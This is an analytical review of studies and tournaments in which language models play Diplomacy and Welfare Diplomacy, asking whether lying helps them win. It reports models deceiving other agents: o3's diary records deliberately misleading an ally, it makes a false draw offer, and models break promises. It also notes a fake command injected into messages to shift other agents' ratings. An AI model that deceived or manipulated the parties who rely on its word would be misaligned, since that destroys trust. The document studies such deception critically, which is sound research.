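The test has two weaknesses. First, removing intents made Cicero only somewhat less truthful. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan when it used intents and 83% when it did not. Second, Brown and colleagues found that the imitation agents responded to the number of messages they received and hardly at all to the content, and Cicero sent more messages without filters. A human ally might pay closer attention to whether the messages were true.

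Among people, lying sometimes helped and sometimes backfired. Peskov and colleagues describe a game in which Italy persuaded England to turn on its ally Germany, then attacked England too. When the others united against it, Italy told each of them that it accepted a draw, and used the time to eliminate Austria. But Italy still ended up sharing the winner's bonus with the remaining players. In another game, Russia broke two promises in a row, nobody believed its excuses, and it was soon eliminated. Honesty didn't guarantee success either. In a third game, a strong Austria sincerely offered friendship to Germany and was eliminated.

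A few stories from twelve games can't establish whether liars win more often. Peskov and colleagues also gave players an unusual incentive to lie by paying $10 to whoever told the most successful lies in each game.

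## Welfare Diplomacy and the exploitation of peaceful agents

In standard Diplomacy, one player can gain only if another loses. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring so that all seven powers can do well at once, and tests language models on the new game. The best models made peace and disbanded their armies, which allowed a single aggressive player to gain by attacking them. They were vulnerable mainly because they had disarmed, not because they were honest, so the result is weak evidence that deceptive agents outperform honest ones. The models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

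### How the scoring rewards disarmament

Units move, support and convoy as before, but three rules change:

- Each winter, after players have built or disbanded units, every power earns welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, which everyone knows in advance. Reaching 18 centres doesn't end it.
- Each player tries to earn as many points as it can for itself, and nobody wins or loses.

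In winter a power may disband as many units as it likes, even if it has enough centres to support them. It can't lose points it has already earned.

A power with five centres and three units therefore earns two points that year. Here is what a power could earn in ten years if it held five centres from the first winter on:

| Policy | Points after ten years |
|---|---|
| Disband every unit in the first winter | 50 |
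| Keep three units throughout | 20 |
| Keep five units until the last winter, then disband them all | 5 |

The last row shows an arms race in which nobody gains ground. Everyone can safely disband their units in the final winter because no turns remain in which to attack.

Mutual disarmament gives each power an incentive to rearm and attack. Suppose all seven powers have disarmed, and in the fifth winter one of them rebuilds three units. If nobody reacts and each unit captures one empty centre a year, the attacker has 14 centres by the eighth winter. It then disbands its units and earns 14 points in each of the last three winters. It finishes with 77 points instead of the 50 it would have earned by staying disarmed, and its victims lose 36 points between them.

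### What could hold the peace in place

Mukobi and colleagues analysed a much simpler board to find out whether disarmament could survive this temptation. Each player has one unit and one home centre, with a neutral centre next to it. The neutral centres all border one another. Under the players' plan, everyone takes the nearest neutral centre, waits until an agreed year, and disbands that winter. If anyone departs from the plan, the others rebuild and take that player's centres.

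A player with two centres and one unit earns one point a year until it disarms and two points a year afterwards. In a ten-year game, everyone gets 20 points if they disarm in the first winter and 11 if they wait until the last winter.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that with six or more players this plan is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by departing from it alone, except when the agreed year is exactly two years before the last. In that case, a player who builds a second unit in the winter when everyone else disbands gives up two points that winter, but can capture enough empty centres over the next two years to come out one point ahead. The others can't start rebuilding until the following winter and may need until the third year to undo its gains. In a longer game they take the centres back, and in a shorter one the cheat can at best break even.

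The threat of joint retaliation keeps the peace, but a punisher gives up a point each winter for every unit it builds. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that the punishers might do better by not punishing, in which case a cheat could reasonably doubt the threat. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents faced the same problem. The proof also covers only the simple board, though Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that similar peaceful equilibria exist on the real map.

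Mukobi and colleagues asked online Diplomacy forums for opinions on Welfare Diplomacy. The experienced players who replied, none of whom had yet played the variant, thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree to peace early and stick to it. They also doubted that disbanding every unit would work and expected betrayals near the end.

### How the language models played

Mukobi and colleagues tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a "base" version of GPT-4 that had not been trained as an assistant in the usual way, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude Instant 1.2, and Meta's Llama 2. They ran five games for each model, with seven copies playing one another. Each game lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. In each round, each copy wrote private reasoning, then provisional orders, then messages.

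The researchers scored each game by its root Nash welfare, which they calculated by dividing each power's points by the number of years, multiplying the seven results together and taking the seventh root. Unlike an ordinary average, this score falls to zero if any power earns nothing. The best possible score is about 4.8 points a year, which the players would get by dividing the 34 centres as evenly as possible and disbanding all their units in the first winter.

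GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 both beat a program that chose its actions at random, but many of the other agents did not. Mukobi and colleagues chart the scores but do not state the figures. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 disarmed steadily over the game. Llama 2 captured no new centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding and rebuilding units.

In the five GPT-4 games that the researchers read closely, the agents took neutral centres, soon began to disband, and never rearmed. They did not consider attacking anyone in their reasoning. But they were not especially good at earning points. In one position from autumn 1903, every power had fewer units than it started with, but six centres were still neutral. France held only its three home centres, even though its army in Marseilles could have moved into Spain.

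The instructions probably encouraged this peacefulness. They said that a power with strong peaceful alliances "might do well to actively disband" some of its forces. They also said that a power would need some units to enforce agreements and defend itself, but the GPT-4 agents seem to have followed that part less closely.

Welfare was much lower when the agents could not exchange messages, and it tended to rise with the number of message rounds. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, found something similar with a much newer model, Google's Gemma 4. They ran five four-year games for each set-up, with five message rounds per phase. Root Nash welfare was higher when the agents could talk than when they were silent or exchanged random messages, so the content of the messages must have mattered.

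In other games, Mohammed and colleagues split the powers into two language groups and had a program translate between them. More units clashed over the same provinces when the program more often translated "disarmament" as "armament". The correlation was modest (0.34 over 75 games), and other translation errors may have contributed to it. Still, the result suggests that false information about disarmament can change what these agents do, even when nobody intends to deceive them.

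### The exploiters

Mukobi and colleagues then tested whether an aggressive player could take advantage of the peaceful ones. They first tried instructing language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than the method they settled on, which combines two programs:

1. The exploiter starts as an ordinary GPT-4 agent.
2. Once the other players have ten or fewer units, or after three years if that comes sooner, a second program takes over its orders and starts conquering. This is one of the silent players that Anthony and colleagues trained for standard no-press Diplomacy.
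3. When an exploiter has captured more than ten centres, or when two years remain, GPT-4 takes over again, disarms and collects welfare points.

The researchers ran five games with a single exploiter, one each for England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey, and five more with different pairs of exploiters. They paired powers that don't border each other because the conquering program could not coordinate with a partner. They compared each exploiter's points with the average the same power had earned in the five games without exploiters.

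A single exploiter gained even without a partner. Pairs of exploiters conquered more of the map but had to share it, so the less successful partner gained less than a lone exploiter did.

The size of the profit is uncertain because the reported figure for each model is the best of five games, one for each choice of exploiter. Even if exploiting made no difference, each game would have a roughly even chance of beating the earlier average, so the best of five would beat it about 97% of the time. The conquests in the two games described below clearly happened, but a typical exploiter may have gained much less than the best one.

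Mukobi and colleagues don't report the victims' losses separately. A victim keeps the points it has already earned but can't earn more from centres it has lost. If a disarmed power with five centres loses them all in the sixth year of a ten-year game, it misses out on 25 points.

Exploiters also depend on having other agents to exploit. Root Nash welfare was lower when all seven players were exploiters than when all seven were ordinary GPT-4 agents.

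### Two games against exploiters

In one game, Germany was the exploiter and the other six powers were GPT-4 agents. By spring 1905 Germany had captured one of England's home centres and built three new units. England had no units left, but in its private reasoning it was still pleased that all the powers, including Germany, were keeping their non-aggression pacts.

France had a single army, in Marseilles. It noticed that Germany had expanded into England and hoped that Germany would now keep the peace. It told Germany it was glad their peaceful coexistence continued, and announced to everyone that its only unit would stay where it was. It did not suggest a joint defence.

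By the following winter Germany had taken home centres from both England and France and could build three more units. Austria wrote privately that Germany's aggression was worrying but did not seem a direct threat, then disbanded its own last unit to earn another point. It knew this was risky but trusted its alliances to protect it.

In the other game, France and Russia were the exploiters. In autumn 1905, French units stood next to Munich, a German home centre that Germany had left empty. Germany recognised that France and Russia were behaving aggressively, but it held all its units in place as a signal of peace and expected its allies to help if anyone attacked. France entered Munich unopposed, and Germany made no plans with those allies in the following turns.

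On the same turn, Russia drove an Austrian unit out of Budapest. Austria responded by telling everyone that it was disbanding its fleet in Trieste and urging them to disarm too. It told Russia that the move was unexpected but that they could continue to coexist peacefully. A year later Russia had captured all of Turkey's centres. Turkey concluded that its strategy had succeeded and that its peaceful alliances, including the one with Russia, were more important than ever.

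### Did the exploiters win by lying?

The exploiters broke their word by attacking players with whom they had exchanged promises of peace. Whether they lied depends on who counts as the speaker. GPT-4 wrote the early promises, presumably without planning to attack, since the researchers' code caused the later attack. But if the speaker is the whole exploiter, including that code, the promises were false from the start because it was bound to attack within a few years.

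The promises may have encouraged the neighbours to disarm, but GPT-4 agents were inclined to disarm anyway, and some continued after the attacks began. Austria could tell that Germany was attacking other powers without detecting any lie, because it had seen Germany take their centres. It still disarmed, judging that Germany was no direct threat to Austria itself. Mukobi and colleagues attribute the losses to agents that left centres undefended, disarmed beside aggressive neighbours and failed to organise a joint defence. The simplest explanation is that the exploiters won by attacking players who could not or would not fight back.

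The victims' honesty did not cause their losses either. France truthfully announced that its army would stay in Marseilles, which could have helped an attacker plan, but the program choosing Germany's orders had learned to play without messages and could not use the information.

*Welfare Diplomacy* did not isolate the effect of the exploiters' false promises. It could have done so by adding an exploiter that sent no messages, or one that announced its attacks in advance. If these had conquered as much as the original exploiters, deception would have contributed nothing.

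The GPT-4 agents were both honest and peaceful, so the two traits are easy to confuse here. An honest player's words match its intentions, while peacefulness depends on what a player does with its units. A player can be one without the other. England might tell Germany, "I'm keeping two fleets, and if you take a centre from France I'll help France take it back." If England means it, the threat is honest, and Germany would find England much harder to exploit. Keeping two fleets for all ten years would reduce England's score by 20 points, but telling the truth about them would lose it nothing and might deter an attack. A peaceful player can also lie, for example by disbanding all its units and falsely claiming that Russia has promised to protect it.

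A Diplomacy player who commented on the rules suggested an honest but armed strategy, in which a power expands to a line its enemies can't break through, keeps enough units to hold it, and disbands the rest. This doesn't require deceiving or trusting anyone. The GPT-4 agents were instead as credulous as DeepMind's Baseline Negotiators, and they had also disbanded the units they would have needed to respond to an attack.

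Mukobi and colleagues also had GPT-4 play standard Diplomacy, where agents captured centres from one another far more often. In one of those games, GPT-4 lied while playing Austria. Russia asked Austria to leave Galicia as a demilitarised zone. Austria agreed and truthfully said that it was moving its army from there to Ukraine, but it also ordered its army in Vienna into Galicia. The researchers saw no deceptive reasoning of this kind in the welfare games they read, which suggests that the model's honesty there depended partly on the scoring.

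### Newer models

No one appears to have published a test of exploiters against models from 2025 or 2026 in Welfare Diplomacy. Mohammed and colleagues used a 2026 model, but they were studying translation, and all seven of their players were ordinary agents. In *DSGBench*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reused the welfare rules with GPT-4o and other models from 2024 or earlier, and combined the results with scores from other games. They observed that models often lost track of important past events in games such as Diplomacy, which a more adaptable opponent could exploit.

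Current models may well be less trusting than GPT-4 was in 2023. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, recent models consistently choose the selfish option in one-off social dilemmas. But players in a one-off game face no retaliation and have no later rounds in which to benefit from cooperating. Welfare Diplomacy has later rounds and allows retaliation, so a model that is selfish in one-off games might still disarm here, or might keep enough units to make an attack unprofitable.

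## The June 2025 tournament between eighteen commercial models

Alex Duffy, then head of AI training at Every, and the developer Tyler Marques created the tournament software with help from other researchers. In Every's summary, OpenAI's o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. There is good evidence that o3 deceived its opponents, but it is much less clear that o3 won because of this or that Claude lost because it was honest.

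### How the games worked

The company Every entered four models from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two each from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and one each from xAI, Meta, Mistral and Nous Research. Seven models played in each game, and the team streamed games live on Twitch.

The first version of the harness gave the models long tables of provinces, units and possible moves. They responded with random moves, many of them illegal, and some games froze. Duffy (2025) explains in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* that the team then switched to plain-text summaries of who held what and which moves mattered. Each model also rated every opponent from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally), and kept a private diary of its goals and its thoughts on past turns.

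Accounts differ on the number of games. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news report on Duffy's article, gives 15. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025), a newsletter from the same week, mentions dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each. Perhaps the team ran dozens and Duffy based his article on 15 of them.

The results are vague too. Firstpost calls o3 the overwhelming winner, credits Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with one win, and says DeepSeek's R1 came close more than once. In a later interview, Every's *We Taught AI to Play Games*, Duffy said o3 won many of the games, Gemini 2.5 Pro also won, and Claude never won.

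### What o3 told others and what it wrote privately

In one game, o3 played Italy and Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany. Every reports that for more than 40 game years, o3 told Germany they were allies while secretly arranging its downfall. Firstpost describes a diary entry, possibly from the same game, in which o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany and was prepared to "exploit German collapse".

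This is better evidence of lying than there is against Cicero, because o3 recorded its own intention. A model could invent such an intention afterwards to explain what it had done, but Duffy said in the interview that some models promised support after writing in their diaries that they would not give it.

In another episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro, again playing Germany, looked likely to win. o3 organised a coalition to stop it, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then took the win at the last moment. Every doesn't explain why o3 protected Germany, but a surviving Germany would have kept some supply centres away from o3's other rivals. o3 deceived its coalition partners by hiding this protection from them, though it didn't need to lie to organise the coalition, since the other players really did need to stop Germany.

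Claude's best-known defeat also involved Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Firstpost, Claude began as Gemini's ally, but o3 persuaded it to change sides in the hope of a four-way draw. o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won. Firstpost doesn't name the Claude model.

The draw o3 offered was never possible. Duffy said that the instructions explicitly ruled out draws and that all the models received the same instructions. If o3 had understood them, its offer was a lie. Claude could have recognized that the offer was false from its own instructions, without knowing o3's intentions.

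All these episodes involve o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in most of them Gemini played Germany, so they could come from a single long game. They are also highlights that Every chose for their drama. They show that o3 could deceive others over many turns, but not how often it did so or how many of its wins depended on deception.

### Models that did well in other ways

Duffy thought Gemini 2.5 Pro won in a completely different way from o3. He said in the interview that it understood the position and its options and was "just great at executing" its plans. Firstpost also mentions alliances and fast, blitzkrieg-like attacks. By these accounts Gemini won mainly by tactics, but they don't show whether it played honestly, and no one has published a count of its lies or broken promises.

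R1 was aggressive and theatrical. It opened one game with the message "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." A threat like this is not deceptive if the player plans to carry it out, and it even helps the victim by warning of the attack. R1's near-wins suggest that a model can do well while being open about at least some of its hostility, though R1 may have lied in other messages.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick doesn't fit well with the idea that lying wins games. Duffy named Llama 4 and o3 as two of the biggest schemers, and Firstpost reports that Maverick was surprisingly good at planning betrayals, but neither account credits Maverick with a win.

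### One game in detail

*Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), an automated summary from Duffy's project, covers a game from 17 May 2025. According to the game's folder name, o3 won as Germany. The game may not have been one of the tournament's 15, but all seven players were models that Every later listed in the tournament.

The summary describes two clear betrayals by o3. In spring 1912, o3 promised Italy and Russia that its army in Galicia would withdraw to Silesia. It proposed a demilitarised zone that included Budapest, and asked Italy to keep its armies still as proof of good faith. Then it moved the army from Galicia into Budapest and gained a supply centre. In autumn 1914, it promised to support a Russian army moving from Warsaw to Ukraine and to keep its own army in Silesia. Instead it used that army to capture Warsaw.

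Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than Claude Opus 4, played Italy. It repeatedly assured Austria that their non-aggression pact still held, then broke the pact by taking Trieste in spring 1902. The next year it captured Vienna with Russian support, but it still lost the game.

The summary counts 84 betrayals in this game, but that number is unreliable. Of the seven betrayals among its ten most interesting moments, three are doubtful:

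- **Italy's conquest of Austria, dated winter 1907.** Units can't move in winter, and Italy had taken Trieste and Vienna years earlier. The summary also admits that it found no explicit promise, and infers one from a reference to a former ally.
- **Italy's failure to support Germany's attack on Warsaw in autumn 1908.** Italy had promised support from its army in Rumania. But Rumania doesn't border Warsaw, so the army could not have given that support.
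- **Austria's move to Albania in spring 1901.** Austria had promised that its fleet in Trieste would remain defensive. The summary itself objects that the move broke the "spirit" of the agreement.

Italy repeated its promise about Warsaw in 1909, but its army again held in Rumania and the German attack failed. The summary describes this as Italy playing both sides, and Italy was discussing action against Germany with Turkey. But o3 had planned around support that was impossible under the rules, apparently for the second year in a row. Either Italy knew the support was impossible and lied, or neither model understood the map. Italy's messages and orders can't show which is true, though its diary might.

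### Did the best models win by lying?

Every's headline claim was that the models that did best "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". Nothing in its description of the tournament suggests that the models trained between games, so "learned" probably just means that they lied. The more important question is whether lying helped them, and answering it would take several kinds of information:

| What a reader would need | What the public accounts contain |
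|---|---|
| Number of games | 15 in Firstpost, "dozens" in Every |
| Games and wins for each model | No table; o3 won many, Gemini 2.5 Pro at least one and Claude none |
| The country each model played | Given for some individual games |
| The opponents each model faced | Given in full for the May game, which may not have counted |
| A definition of a lie | None; the automated summary uses loose categories such as "betrayal" |
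| How often each model lied | No counts; only Duffy's impression of who schemed most |
| Wins by models that lied little | Possibly Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but without a count of its lies |

The team also published its code and prompts, so others can run new games. A later paper by the same group did count broken promises.

o3 probably was the strongest player. An average player entering all 15 games could expect about two wins, and Firstpost would hardly call a model with two wins the overwhelming winner. But o3 may also have been better at planning, at reading the map or at writing valid orders. Duffy noticed that some models produced correct orders more reliably than others. He also praised o3 for recognising when a rival was becoming too strong and cutting it down, which a player can do honestly.

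Every observed that R1's personality changed with the country it played. The country a model plays may therefore affect both how much it lies and how often it wins, so lying and winning could be correlated even if lying did not help.

Most models also played too few games for their results to show much. Fifteen games have 105 seats, or about six per model if the team divided them equally. A model exactly as good as its opponents would have a 40% chance of winning none of its six games. Claude Opus 4's lack of wins would therefore be weak evidence that it was a poor player, and even weaker evidence that honesty was the reason. If the three Claude models played 17 or 18 games between them, equally good players would have about a 7% chance of winning none. That is more suggestive, but one of the three sometimes broke its promises in the May game.

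### Three explanations for Claude's losses

In the interview, Every's Dan Shipper said that Claude "kept losing because it was too honest". Duffy agreed, but the reason he gave was that Claude kept pushing for a draw, which isn't the same as being honest. Claude Opus 4 might have lost because it refused to lie, refused to attack, or believed other players' lies.

Suppose Claude plays France, and Germany has left Munich empty. If Claude refuses to lie, it can still plan to take Munich, but if Germany asks about its plans, Claude must admit them or avoid answering, and Germany may then defend the province. If Claude refuses to attack, it leaves Munich alone regardless of what it has told Germany. If Claude believes liars, it may accept Germany's false promise to stay out of Burgundy, move its own army elsewhere, and lose the province.

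Refusing to attack would most easily explain a complete lack of wins. A player that never attacked could not win unless others handed over their centres, because taking all twelve unowned supply centres would give it only 15, or 16 if it was Russia, and it needs 18. An honest player does not face this limit, because it can attack neighbours to whom it has promised nothing, or warn an ally before ending their pact.

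The newsletter Every says the Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat, which fits this explanation well. The claim that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone is harder to interpret, because the model may have objected to breaking promises or to attacking. Its reluctance may also have depended on the prompt, since Duffy later said that changing the prompt made a huge difference to how models played.

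Claude's response to the offer of a four-way draw also suggests credulity. It gave up its alliance with Gemini for an outcome that its instructions ruled out, and left itself open to o3. Refusing to lie played no obvious part in that defeat, because Claude could have rejected the offer, or accepted it while guarding against an attack, without saying anything false. Its wish for peace probably made the offer more attractive, so the second and third explanations may both be partly right.

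Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, which also discusses newer models, reports that all the models except Claude Opus 4 rated their relationships with other powers much lower as they gained supply centres. A player in the lead has good reason to be suspicious, because the others need to stop it, so Claude may have been too trusting when it was strongest. But a friendly rating could also reflect a reluctance to make enemies, and doesn't show that Claude believed what its neighbours told it.

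Researchers could separate the three explanations by giving one Claude model different instructions in otherwise identical games. One version could be allowed to lie. Another would have to tell the truth but attack whenever it could do so without breaking a promise. A third would check whether each neighbour's past orders matched its promises before relying on a new promise. If the second or third version started winning while still telling the truth, honesty could not have been the main reason for Claude's losses.

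## The August 2025 benchmark that counted broken promises

Duffy, Marques and five co-authors turned the tournament into a benchmark, or standard test, and released their paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, two months later, in August 2025. A peer-reviewed version appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Each model played the same country against the same opponents, and for four models the team also counted broken promises.

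Among those four, the model that broke the most promises scored about the same as the one that broke the fewest. But the count includes many broken promises that probably weren't deceitful, and it covers neither o3 nor any Claude model, so it can't show what decided the tournament.

### How a turn works

The harness is an improved version of the tournament's, and it is simple enough that a fairly small model can finish a game. Its text summary of the board shows who holds what and the orders from earlier turns. For each of the model's units, the summary lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres the model doesn't own.

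Each turn then has three steps:

1. **Negotiation.** The models write messages at the same time, to one another or to everyone. The benchmark allowed three rounds per turn.
2. **Diary.** Each model privately summarises the negotiations, states what it intends to do, and updates its goals and its ratings of the other powers.
3. **Orders.** The model sees a list of legal moves for its units, reasons about them and writes its orders. If it takes more than 30 seconds or writes an invalid order, the harness tries again. If that fails too, the unit holds.

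The diary instructions tell the model to record which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. These entries could help distinguish lies from changes of mind, though the instruction to state its intentions may also remind a model that it can break a deal. The instructions also say that the model won't see the full negotiations when it writes its orders, so it could break a promise only because it left that promise out of its diary. This may be rare, since the order-stage template has a space for the latest messages.

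The published instructions neither encourage nor forbid lying, but they encourage conquest. They give each model the goal of controlling 18 supply centres, tell it to "Expand aggressively", and add at the order stage that "Nothing else will do." Duffy and colleagues describe these as simple instructions meant to show how models behave without coaching. But they are hardly neutral, since a model that played peacefully would be disregarding part of them.

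### The test and the scores

Each model played France in 20 games, with six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral, as its opponents. Games ended in 1925 if nobody had won by then. The team scored each game as follows:

Game Score = Y + C + W × (1925 − year of the win)

Y is the year the model was eliminated, or 1925 if it survived. C is the number of centres it held at that point, and W is 1 if it won and 0 if it didn't. The published scores make sense only if years count from 1900, so that surviving to 1925 is worth 25 points. A France that survives with ten centres scores 35, and one eliminated in 1910 scores 10. If France wins in 1915 with 18 centres, it scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Survival earns many points, although the models' instructions are only about conquest.

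These were some of the average scores:

| Model | Game Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |

The first six are too close to rank with confidence. Across all twelve models in the full table, scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. So generally capable models tended to do well, and any effect of lying would be in addition to that.

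Claude Opus 4 isn't in the score table, although Duffy and colleagues list it among the models they evaluated and include it in their chart of how models rated one another. The benchmark can't show whether it really plays badly. In August 2025, Every charted a similar set of 20 games played as France and reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model with the basic instructions, while o3 led overall. Every doesn't report how often Sonnet 4 broke promises, so this isn't evidence that honesty helps. It does show that at least one Claude model could compete when the opponents were weak.

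The benchmark team also found that instructions to attack could make a large difference. Models held their units too often, so the researchers rewrote the instructions in three steps. The last version equated holding with a win rate of zero and required the model to list the centres it would capture. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from 3 wins in 10 games to 9.

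Better examples of support orders may explain part of this gain, but none of the changes that Duffy and colleagues describe concerned honesty. The result strengthens the case that Claude Opus 4 lost the tournament because it was reluctant to attack. GPT-5 also turned from "a patsy into a formidable contender" when given aggressive instructions, according to Every.

### How the judges counted promises

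To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues examined eight games for each of four models. They used two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as judges. The first extracted promises from France's messages and classified each as defence, neutrality, offence or support. Where it found several possible promises, the researchers kept only the one with the highest confidence. The second compared that promise with France's next set of orders to determine whether France had kept it.

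The table gives the share of promises each model broke. The figures in brackets show how common each type was among that model's promises.

| Type of promise | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 49.3% (13.3%) | 28.7% (27.8%) | 34.1% (7.9%) | 18.9% (14.7%) |
| Neutrality, such as staying out of a war | 29.9% (30.4%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 10.4% (41.8%) |
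| Offence, such as a joint attack | 61.6% (47.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 59.8% (25.2%) |
| Support for another player's unit | 71.8% (8.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | 74.4% (17.7%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
| All promises | 51.2% | about 46% | about 44% | 35.2% |

Duffy and colleagues state the overall rates for Kimi-K2 and Gemini. The other two follow from the figures for each type.

Kimi-K2 and Gemini are the most useful pair to compare because both were among the top scorers. Kimi-K2's broken-promise rate was 16 percentage points higher, but its Game Score was only 1.1 points higher. If the published margins are 95% confidence intervals, that 1.1-point difference is uncertain by about 4.6 points either way, so Kimi-K2 could be several points better than Gemini or a few points worse.

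The other two models don't show a clear pattern either. Mistral-Small broke more promises than Gemini and scored 8.4 points lower. Qwen3 also broke more promises than Gemini and scored lower, regardless of which of the benchmark's two Qwen3 versions the judges examined. Four models are far too few to establish a general relationship, especially because they differ in ability. But Gemini's result suggests that a model can do well without breaking promises often, at least against weak opponents.

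### Why the count overstates deceit

Duffy and colleagues present their method as a way to detect and quantify deceptive behaviour. But it counts a promise as broken when the agent fails to act on it, and the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders, some of which were presumably attempts to keep a promise.

Support promises are the hardest to keep. If France promises to support England's army into Belgium, France must have a unit next to Belgium, and its order must correctly name the English army and the provinces it is leaving and entering. The harness lists the supports France can give its own units, but under the instructions the model has to work out for itself which supports it can give to other players' units. Duffy and colleagues observed that models seldom wrote support orders and often got them wrong, so it isn't surprising that all four models broke roughly two-thirds to three-quarters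 of their support promises.

The researchers suggest instead that models understand the strategic cost of a promise and break the ones that would most limit their freedom. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that models are passive and make mistakes. When a unit holds, whether by the model's choice or because the harness rejected its order, the model breaks any promise to attack or give support with that unit and keeps any promise not to attack. Before the researchers rewrote the instructions, more than half of Mistral-Small's orders were holds. It broke 78% of its promises to attack but only 23% of its promises to stay neutral.

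The judges' instructions probably inflated the count further. Under them, "Let's..." and "We should..." counted as implicit agreements. If France wrote "Let's attack Munich together" and Italy refused, France might sensibly call off the attack, and a judge might then record a broken promise. The second judge also looked only at the next set of orders, so a promise to help in two turns' time could look broken before it was due.

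The judges weren't very consistent either. Duffy and colleagues checked 50 messages with three copies of GPT-4o that differed only in their randomness setting. The copies agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which means their agreement was halfway between the level expected by chance (about 68%) and 100%. Copies of one model may also share the same misunderstandings, and the researchers don't report checking the verdicts against human ones.

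Mistakes can't explain everything, though, because models can break promises at a high rate even without difficult orders. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a model only had to choose the action it had announced, and models still chose a different one in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers had assigned those announcements, so the models may have treated them as less binding than promises of their own.

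Promises not to attack are better evidence of betrayal because a model usually has to act to break them. Kimi-K2 and Gemini differed most on these promises. Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of its defence promises and 29.9% of its neutrality promises, while Gemini broke 18.9% and 10.4%. Their rates for attacks and support were much closer. Kimi-K2 was therefore probably more treacherous than Gemini, even if the overall figures overstate both models' treachery. Its advantage in score is still small and uncertain.

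The count also misses lies that contain no promise and some delayed betrayals. If a player makes peace and attacks a year later, the second judge treats the promise as kept.

The diaries could have made the count more informative, as the private plans did in *When Agents Lie*. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of another game of conquest, inferred deception from each agent's private reasoning and separately recorded whether the agent kept its agreements. It found deceptive messages in 20.2% of the negotiations of its standard agents and 31.2% of those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A similar analysis of the Diplomacy diaries might show how many of Kimi-K2's broken promises were lies, though the evidence would be slightly weaker because the models wrote their diaries after negotiating, and their plans may have changed by then.

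### Does being well liked hold a player back?

Players usually become less popular as their armies grow, so Duffy and colleagues compared how the other powers rated each model at a given army size. Of the two highest scorers, o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even when it had a large army, while they were much cooler towards Kimi-K2.

The researchers suspected that good relations were slowing o3 down by making it less likely to take centres from friendly powers. They reran the benchmark without communication to test this, and o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points when the models could talk (p = 0.79). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

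Their explanation is plausible, and it would mean that having friends can hurt a player. But Kimi-K2 might instead have gained more from talking, for example because its threats worked on Devstral-Small. Communication also may not have changed the gap at all. Only one of the two gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. By a rough calculation from the p-values, chance alone would produce a change this large more than a third of the time.

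Even if the explanation is right, it concerns friendship more than honesty. No one counted o3's promises in these games, so its friends may have been wrong to trust it. Every had portrayed o3 as the master of deception in the tournament. If o3 was now holding back out of loyalty, that description was at best incomplete.

The ratings also suggest that Kimi-K2 didn't succeed mainly by posing as a friend. In 60% to 70% of cases, it and the other power gave each other the same rating. A player that regularly fooled its neighbours would more often have rated them as enemies while they rated it as an ally. According to the researchers' tone-scoring software, Kimi-K2's messages were openly aggressive from early in the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept a mild tone throughout and did about as well in the game.

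### Lies and apologies as ways to persuade

The clearest evidence that lying helped comes from a separate experiment on persuasion. Duffy and colleagues set up a 1920 position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in one round of negotiations, using a method they assigned. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials for each method. Mistral-Small played every other power.

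An attempt counted as a success if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if the new rating was only "unfriendly". Lying and sincere apology did much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which hardly worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini had little success with any of these methods. The researchers also injected a fake command into Turkey's messages, which shifted the ratings more than ordinary persuasion did.

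However, lies succeeded only 11% of the time, and apologies were also effective. An honest player can apologise, so the experiment doesn't show that Turkey needed to lie. It also doesn't quite show that honesty works equally well, because the researchers told Turkey to apologise sincerely but don't report checking whether its apologies were true or whether it kept any promises in them.

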